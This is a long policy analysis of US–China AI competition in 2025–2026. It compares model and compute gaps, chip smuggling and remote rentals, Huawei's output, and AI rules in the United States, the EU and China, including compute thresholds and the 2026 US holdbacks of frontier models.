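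The measures differ on whether the gap has narrowed or widened. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's models arrived closer to the frontier than R1 had. According to the forum post, the gap was smallest around R1's release. Tunguz's chart of votes on Chatbot Arena shows open and closed models level for nearly a year after R1, until American models moved clearly ahead in 2026. He attributed that lead partly to the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would support the Foundation for American Innovation's prediction that newer American chips would widen the gap.

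Evidence from ordinary use also suggests a wider gap than the headline scores do. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, within a point of Opus 5.5. On Agent Arena, which ranks models using people's real work with AI agents, it came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall, according to a Chinese technology site (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The ranking is based on signs of success or failure in those work sessions, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. Thirteenth place can't be converted into a lag in months, and several of the models above K3.1 Pro may be versions of one company's model.

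All these figures probably understate the American lead, because they include only models that outsiders can test. Raschka warned that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. When R1 came out, OpenAI already had o3 but had not released it. If an American company keeps a model private for four months and a Chinese company matches it two months after its release, the Chinese company is six months behind. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though a company trying to catch up has less reason to.

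### How much less computing power China has

Estimates of the gap in computing power are closer to each other than estimates of the gap between models. Wang put the American advantage in computing power at about seven times. Parrack (2026) put it at nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought.

Rhodium Group projected the gap in computing power between the United States and China to 2030 in two scenarios. It measured the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including from chips they smuggle in or rent abroad.

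| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump makes deals, and Chinese companies rent American chips through big American cloud companies | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Washington stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws H200 licences | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Rhodium expected an outcome between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House would keep the government from committing to either. Both scenarios assume that officials close the unregulated routes. In the first, officials replace them with rentals they can supervise.

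According to Rhodium, strict enforcement would double the gap in computing power in 2027 from sixfold to 12-fold. If the American total is the same either way, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power, so Rhodium assumes that about half of what they would otherwise use depends on routes that Washington could close. The figures for 2030 depend more on Chinese factories. Under strict enforcement, fast growth in Chinese chip production would give Chinese companies 3.4 times as much computing power as slow growth (17 ÷ 5).

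The ratio is an imperfect comparison because American companies also own data centers abroad and Chinese companies can use some data centers in the United States. It also doesn't measure how many chips one company can put into a single training run.

Brookings attributed the chip shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as to export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, over four times Alibaba's annual figure. The two causes are hard to separate because Alibaba might spend more if it could buy the chips it wanted, and investors might offer Chinese startups more money if those startups could use it to buy computing power.

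### Smuggled and rented chips

Amodei doubted that smugglers could hide $10 billion of trade or move a million chips. Later estimates of smuggling are close to those figures or above them.

Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a median estimate of 660,000. At Amodei's figure of $20,000 per chip, 660,000 H100s would be worth about $13 billion. The median equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. If the highest figure is right, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was smuggled.

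SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s or a smaller number of newer, faster chips. The 1.1 million figure is within Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of 2026.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents part of SemiAnalysis's evidence, which comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this difference has an innocent explanation, because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only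 in China's figures.

The prices are more suspicious. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues valued this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Recent models use about 2 kilowatts per chip, so these would use some 0.4 gigawatts. The published statistics therefore support only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and private sources that SemiAnalysis uses in the data it sells. The $11 billion may also include Nvidia's licensed sales, which are legal.

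Renting chips in foreign data centers was probably a larger source of computing power in 2026, and much of it was legal until November. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that cites the South China Morning Post, put Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centers at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It gave a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that forecast was made before the Commerce Department restricted such rentals.

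That rule and the scandal over Megaspeed had immediate effects. Nanos and colleagues collected reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for data centers with Chinese tenants. They also noted that a gap remained in early December, when a Chinese company could still build a data center in the United States and use it from China.

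### What Huawei can make

Supporters of the controls were right, at least up to 2026, that China lagged in AI chips. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Combining the gaps in quantity and speed, Somala and Bye concluded that Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

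The Council on Foreign Relations had forecast almost the same result. It expected Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, even if Huawei made more chips than anyone had publicly predicted.

These estimates make it possible to compare China's main sources of computing power.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
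| Foreign data centers used remotely in 2026 | 1 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | About 750,000 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026, for comparison | About 19 million |

Huawei's figure in the table is based on 1.5 million chips, each with half the computing power of an H100. Nvidia's figure is 25 times as large. The table leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought legally, such as the H20. Even without those, American chips smuggled to or rented by Chinese companies probably provided more computing power than a full year of Huawei's production.

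Huawei faces two main obstacles, and export controls contribute to both. SMIC, which makes its processors, can't buy the machines needed to print the smallest transistors, and Somala and Bye didn't expect Chinese versions before 2030. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. SemiAnalysis identified memory as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025). Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

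Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia links 72 in a single rack at full speed. But when thousands of chips share data, some connections must be slower than others. Huawei also plans to stack processors on top of each other from 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to, to fit more transistors into the same space. Somala and Bye thought Huawei would still be about four years behind in 2030.

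Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In 2026, the Chinese government drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers that would use 80% Chinese chips. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, noted that a shortage of those chips could delay the network past its 2028 target.

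Critics had predicted that the controls would speed up the Chinese chip industry, and that may have happened, since Huawei has brought its plans forward. But by late 2026 Huawei was still far from replacing the American chips that Chinese companies would lose under strict enforcement.

### A small gap in models, a large gap in compute

Suppose American developers have seven times as much compute, both sides know the same methods, and those methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year. Chinese developers would reach each capability after:

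lag in years = ln 7 / ln r

The table gives the result for three of the estimates of r discussed earlier, along with a calculation that works backwards from the eight-month lag CAISI measured.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag expected from a 7-fold gap | Gap implied by an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 17 months | 2.5-fold |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 3.3-fold |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 4.6-fold |

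Even CAISI's estimate of the lag is shorter than any of the expected lags, and Raschka's is much shorter. Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than expected from the countries' total computing power.

Critics of the controls can take this as proof that chips matter less than Washington thinks, because good engineers can find better methods and published research lets everyone use them. Moonshot's models are the best evidence for this view, since they came closer to the frontier than R1 did while the controls remained in force. But Moonshot also used more compute. It built K3.1 Pro on the same base model as K3 and gave it "substantially more" reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Amodei had predicted that this stage of training would become too expensive for companies with few chips. Moonshot evidently had enough chips to train K3.1 Pro, though it has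 not published how much compute it used.

Supporters of the controls can answer that Chinese companies stayed close by evading them. The evidence for this is much stronger than in January 2025, because estimates of smuggled and rented chips are now in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Distillation may have helped as well. Anthropic wants the government to act against both evasion and distillation, and argues that this could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. But evasion can't be the whole explanation, because Rhodium's estimates already include smuggled and rented chips and still show a sixfold or sevenfold gap.

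Much of the remaining difference may come from how companies use their chips. National totals include the chips that serve customers, and American companies have many more customers. The American total is also divided among several competing laboratories. A Chinese company that uses a larger share of its chips for training can therefore come close to matching one American laboratory's best model, even while China as a whole remains far behind in chips. This fits Ball's argument that the controls can limit wide use of AI but can't stop a single good model.

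Serving many users may also help a company build its next model. Parrack argued that as AI systems take over more research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article, adds that closed laboratories could train their models on feedback from their own users, and that AI revenue pays for further investment. If they are right, a shortage of chips for serving customers would eventually also reduce the quality of Chinese models.

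Open weights weaken Ball's argument outside China. A company that publishes its weights doesn't need its own chips to reach foreign users, because other companies can run the model for those users. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argued that American chips and cloud services were helping Chinese models spread. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips. Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so running it takes the memory of at least 18 H100s. That favours countries with many advanced chips, regardless of who built the model.

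Evasion of the export controls and differences in how chips are used explain the evidence better than the claim that chips don't matter. DeepSeek blamed a shortage of training compute for a specific weakness, and Chinese companies went to great trouble and expense to get American chips. The controls have limited China's computing power, but its best developers have still come within months of the frontier.

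### What to watch in 2027

The tighter enforcement of November 2026 may provide a better test than DeepSeek did, especially once the grace period for existing foreign data centers ends in February 2027. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, noted that Washington and American laboratories had acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation in the same month. To illustrate the expected result, he described the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cited experts who expected the new restrictions to limit access to chips in the short term.

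By the formula above, doubling the compute gap would add about four to six months to the lag if training compute falls in proportion to total compute. The effect would be easier to see in the second half of 2027, because companies will build their early 2027 models largely with chips they already had.

Several observations would help to separate the explanations:

- **The lag on private tests.** If CAISI finds Chinese models still about eight months behind in late 2027, although Chinese companies have lost many of their chips, chips matter less than supporters believe. If the lag grows to a year or more, evasion was keeping those companies close.
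- **The price of servers entering China from Southeast Asia.** If it stays near $400,000, smuggling has probably continued, and a stable lag would say little about controls that work.
- **Prices and waiting times.** In October Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5. If Chinese companies keep releasing strong models but raise prices, limit use or turn customers away, the shortage is affecting wide use more than training.
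- **Huawei's supply of memory.** If Chinese factories produce much more high-bandwidth memory than Epoch AI expects, Chinese companies could replace lost American chips, and a stable lag would then show only that they had found another supplier.

A longer lag could also come from the campaign against distillation, which began at almost the same time. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the lag in skills that a student model can copy from a teacher model's answers with the lag in broad factual knowledge, which DeepSeek said depends on pre-training compute. If Chinese models fall behind mainly in factual knowledge, a chip shortage is the more likely cause.

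## What AI rules actually required of American and Chinese developers

The rules give little support to Sacks's claim that Biden's executive order held American companies back while China left its own free. Biden's order required a few companies to file reports, and an American company that trained V3 would not have had to file one. China had required companies to register their public chatbots since 2023. The American government did later hold back some of the country's best models, in June 2026 under Trump.

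### What Biden's order asked for

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each company had to give the government:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attackers
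- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done about them.

Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The order did not require developers to wait for a reply or get permission before releasing a model.

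Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, this applied to a data center with fast internal links that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That would take about 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, a fiftieth of the threshold.

The order lasted almost 15 months, but it allowed 90 days for setting up the reports, so developers had to file them for only about a year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

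Few companies are likely to have had much to report. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which drew on Epoch AI's database of notable models, listed Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest model for 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4o as the largest for 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. If these estimates are right, nobody released a model above the threshold while the order was in force. Two models had exceeded the threshold by April 2025, so their developers were probably reporting on training runs in the order's last months.

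Those companies could easily afford the paperwork. Harned quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP cost $70 million to $100 million. At V3's cost per operation, the same training run would have cost about $170 million.

V3's training compute was well below the thresholds in both the order and the European Union's AI Act, so an American company could have trained the same model without reporting it or taking on the extra European duties. The thresholds therefore gave DeepSeek no advantage over an American developer of a similar model. Sacks's complaint could apply only to the few companies training much larger models, and even they didn't have to wait for approval.

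### State laws after DeepSeek

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024, before DeepSeek released V3. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less.

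Newsom signed the replacement, SB 53, in September 2025, eight months after R1's release, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP despite DeepSeek's models. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute from pre-training to later stages.

SB 53 requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish a report on it by the time of release and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers.

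A startup could therefore train a model above the threshold without having to write a safety framework. From 2027, SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though only legislators can change them.

The law depends heavily on what developers choose to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while officials check their claims. Its title comes from a phrase in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Ziosi's report treats the question of which companies to cover as one California has yet to settle. Ball, who had warned about state AI bills in January 2025, advised on Ziosi's report and has since joined OpenAI.

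New York's RAISE Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself used more than $5 million of compute. This provision would probably not have covered DeepSeek's models, even if the company had worked in New York, because the teacher model had to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. R1, the teacher of DeepSeek's six small models, was far below that, and so was GPT-4o by Kumar and Manning's figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027.

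Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two. KPMG (2026) suggested that laws this similar could become a de facto national standard. Their similarity weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier developers, because a company can reuse most of its work for California in the other two states.

The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but its paper *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

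Stricter rules may come. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) notes that California still sets no safety standard that models must meet before release, and that its new system of approved auditors is voluntary. But on 18 September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside checks and ways to shut models down. The federal bill drafted in June 2026 to replace state rules on AI development would have required third-party audits, according to EY (2026), and so would have gone further than SB 53 in that respect.

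### Europe's threshold and the power to go below it

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the American laws do. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is far below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. An American developer offering V3 in Europe would have had to meet these basic requirements from August 2025.

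Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* (2025) lists the extra duties for developers of models above the threshold. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception.

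The European Commission can also impose these duties on a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP by designating it as a systemic risk. It may consider the model's capabilities, number of users, size and training data. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thought the Commission was very likely to consider DeepSeek for designation. The European rule never depended on compute alone, so V3 is a weaker argument against it than against the American rules.

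The Commission's power to designate a model for its capabilities also helps with a loophole that Harned described. A company could train a large teacher model, keep it out of Europe, and sell Europeans only a small student model distilled from it. The Commission could still designate the student.

In 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, gave two reasons to revise the threshold, one for raising it and one for lowering it. Many models were probably already above it, but DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the threshold should change over time and that officials should use capability tests alongside it.

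The Commission has to update the threshold when technology requires, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ when Third Way, a Washington think tank, compared it with the California and New York laws. For models like V3, the Commission's power to designate individual models has mattered more than any change to the threshold.

### How many models the thresholds cover

A fixed threshold covers more models as companies build larger ones. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed that level by the end of 2028.

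| Threshold | April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 40% of each year's total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

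If the number of models grew steadily towards the median forecasts, about 65 would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 and about 10 would exceed 10²⁶. These figures are interpolations, but they suggest that the American state laws still cover few models.

The forecast includes some models that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate, such as those offered only in China. It may miss companies that take on duties of their own by modifying someone else's model. And because one company often has several models above a threshold, far fewer companies than models would have to comply.

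Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A law covering only models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to a stable number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year through 2028.

### What compliance might cost

Developers don't usually publish what they spend on complying with these laws, so claims about the size of the handicap are mostly assertion. For a rough estimate, suppose a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold employs 20 people full-time on the law, at $300,000 each. That comes to $6 million a year, or 1.2% of its revenue. The share would be smaller for a larger company.

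However, the largest cost of a rule may come from delay. If engineers have to delay a release while lawyers finish a report, the company could lose far more than the lawyers' pay. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day of release, so a well-organised company can prepare it during its own testing.

### China's rules for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, before Biden signed his executive order on AI. They require a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators test a chatbot before they let the company offer it to the Chinese public.

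China's AI rules are mostly about content. A service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that the government considers a threat to state power or national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should check this. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on an acceptable list, so the company can't pass with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

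These rules leave a lot of room for research. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so DeepSeek could train and test V3 without registering it. They also don't cover the use of DeepSeek's weights abroad. Regulators have not used the rules to keep chatbots scarce, and had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

Sacks was right that China had not copied Biden's order, but wrong if he meant that China left its developers free. On the day DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese company needed the state's clearance to offer a chatbot to the public at home, while an American company did not. It is unknown whether getting clearance took a Chinese company more time than the reports Biden's order required took an American one. Filtering political answers may take little work for a company that knows what its regulators want, though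 it has to repeat that work as the rules and its models change.

The two countries were also regulating different dangers. Tests by Anthropic and CAISI suggest that China's rules did little to stop DeepSeek's models from helping with the kinds of harm that worried American officials. The rules are therefore good evidence against the claim that Chinese developers are unregulated, but they don't show that those developers have to spend as much as American companies on preventing catastrophic misuse.

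### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Twenty-three of these concern AI, according to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reported that a separate rule requiring companies to register before exporting listed technologies took effect the same day.

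The draft would ban the export of large models trained on what the government classes as "core data", and of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It also lists designs for some AI chips. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster, describes three tests for large models in general: training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world.

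China thus proposed the same compute threshold Biden had used. The other two tests address the weakness V3 exposed. R1 was far below the compute and size thresholds, but its first-place tie on Chatbot Arena suggests that it would have met the capability test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold.

The practical effect may be small. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API, which lets a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that the draft also offers automatic licences for open-source releases. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed their registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement.

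Officials took comments on the draft until 15 November. If they adopt it as written, Chinese companies would have more paperwork but could still publish their model weights. The government would also gain a way to stop a release if it changed its mind, which matters more in the long run than the current automatic licences.

### The models that Washington held back

There is no documented case of Biden's order or SB 53 delaying an American model. European rules, however, have affected where companies offer their models. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there, but it kept developing them and offered them elsewhere. A shortage of chips has delayed access to at least one model. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI was releasing GPT-4.5 first to its highest-paying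 subscribers because the company was "out of GPUs".

The best evidence that government action can delay an American model comes from June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and given it only to selected partners. Trump responded on 2 June with an order on advanced AI and security. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities, not on training compute. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

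The order makes participation voluntary and does not authorise compulsory licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Officials feared that attackers could get around those safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, explains that the government barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. That included some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. Fortune (2026) called the government's action the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

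The administration next asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it gave access only to a small group.

| Model | Restricted from | Restriction ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 |
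| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 (clearance for a broad launch) | 12 |

The dates of OpenAI's delay come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which called Biden's requirements "small in comparison" with Trump's. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the voluntary programme as a licensing system in practice. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

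Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The delays support the general point that government approval takes time. Nineteen days is about a sixth of a four-month lead. But the companies had already built these models and could mostly continue their research, so the delays mainly affected customers. The ban on foreign employees could have done more damage if it had lasted.

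These delays are poor evidence against the rules that Sacks had criticised, because no compute threshold or state law caused them. After revoking Biden's order, the administration imposed them using its existing export control powers. Sacks warned in July against making companies wait for federal approval, just after the government he advised had held back models from two companies. The 19-day wait may also have been worth it if attackers really could have used Fable 5 to break into computer systems.

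The new system is harder for companies to plan around than a published rule. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Developers also can't predict the result of a classified test before training, though they can predict whether a model will cross a compute threshold.

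### Measuring a handicap

Companies could show whether rules slow them down by publishing four dates for each model: when training ended, when the model passed internal safety tests, when the company was otherwise ready to release it, and when the company released it. Recording the reason for any gap between the last two dates would distinguish legal delays from those caused by chip shortages or the company's own caution. Records of staff time would show how much work the required reports took.

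Researchers could also look for signs that developers are staying below the thresholds. If SB 53 is a serious burden, an unusual number of models should have training compute just below 10²⁶ FLOP after January 2026, and companies with revenue just under $500 million should behave differently from those just over it. With only about ten models above the compute threshold, such patterns would be hard to tell from chance for now. New York's law will provide a second test in 2027, although most of the companies it covers will already be complying with California's.

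## Can chip controls abroad be combined with no compute oversight at home?

After DeepSeek's releases, several prominent Americans supported controls on chip exports to China but opposed domestic rules based on training compute. Ball defended the chip controls and argued in his newsletter that compute thresholds don't work. OpenAI asked the White House to keep the controls and to protect OpenAI from state laws like SB 1047, which used a compute threshold.

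Critics can object that supporting chip controls abroad conflicts with opposing compute oversight at home. The case for controls assumes that computing power largely determines who leads in AI. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) called compute the likely "decisive factor" because frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. If differences in scale explain the gap between American and Chinese models, they should also explain gaps among American models, and regulators could find the most powerful ones by looking for the largest training runs. Denying chips to China should achieve little if compute is a poor guide to capability.

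### A ratio and a threshold

A simple model shows which versions of the combination survive this objection. Suppose capability depends on effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose also that the United States has six times as much compute as China, that developers in both countries learn the same methods, and that efficiency improves fourfold a year. Efficiency then cancels out of the comparison between the countries:

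(American compute × efficiency) / (Chinese compute × efficiency) = American compute / Chinese compute = 6

A fixed compute threshold gets no such protection, because it counts operations and ignores how much each one achieves.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| American effective compute | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| Chinese effective compute | 1 | 4 | 16 |
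| Ratio | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training compute for a capability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

China reaches the American starting level of 6 after ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If stricter enforcement doubled the gap to 12-fold, China would need about 21 months, only six months more, because efficiency doubles every six months.

One can therefore consistently believe that chip controls matter and that fixed thresholds lose their meaning. Ball made roughly this argument. He wrote that the methods behind reasoning models are knowledge, which "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized", whereas governments can restrict chips.

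If compute determines how good Chinese models are, it is also evidence of how good American ones are. In the model, an American company with six times its rival's compute also has six times the effective compute. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most of the performance of the best models applies to American companies too. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as methods improve, but one set at a tenth of the largest training run would still identify the leaders. Someone who supports chip controls because compute produces better models should accept that this moving threshold is informative, even if they oppose placing duties on the companies above it.

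Some chip controls, like a fixed threshold, become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier can rent a Chinese company the equivalent of about 760 H800s without a licence, enough to train a model like V3 in about five months. If efficiency improves fourfold, the same chips could train an equally good model in little more than five weeks. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit to deny China a particular capability.

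### What the model leaves out

New methods don't reach every company at the same time. If American companies kept their improvements secret for six months, their methods would stay twice as efficient as China's, and a 6-fold gap in compute would become a 12-fold gap in effective compute. Secrecy would also make a domestic compute threshold less reliable, because a company with unusually good methods could build a leading model while staying below it.

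Distillation lets a developer obtain capabilities that its own compute could not have produced. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. The more a Chinese model owes to distillation, the less its quality depends on Chinese compute. Likewise, an American model distilled from another can stay below a compute threshold while its quality depends less on its own training compute. People who cite distillation as an argument against thresholds should therefore also count it against chip controls.

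The model also treats all compute as training compute, although companies use much of it to serve customers. Parrack calculated how much would be left for running models if China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount. If the United States started with nine units and China with one, they would have 8.5 and 0.5 units left, a ratio of 17. If four American companies each matched China's research compute instead, the ratio would be 14.

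Extra compute also speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimated that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5.

These omissions help to sort the common arguments against thresholds by what they imply for chip controls:

| Why a fixed threshold misses capable models | Effect on the case for chip controls |
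|---|---|
| Everyone adopts better training methods | None, because the ratio stays the same |
| Developers distil stronger models | Weakens it, unless companies can prevent the copying |
| Reinforcement learning adds a lot for little compute | Weakens it for as long as this training stays cheap |
| Models use more compute when they answer | Strengthens it, because running them takes more chips |

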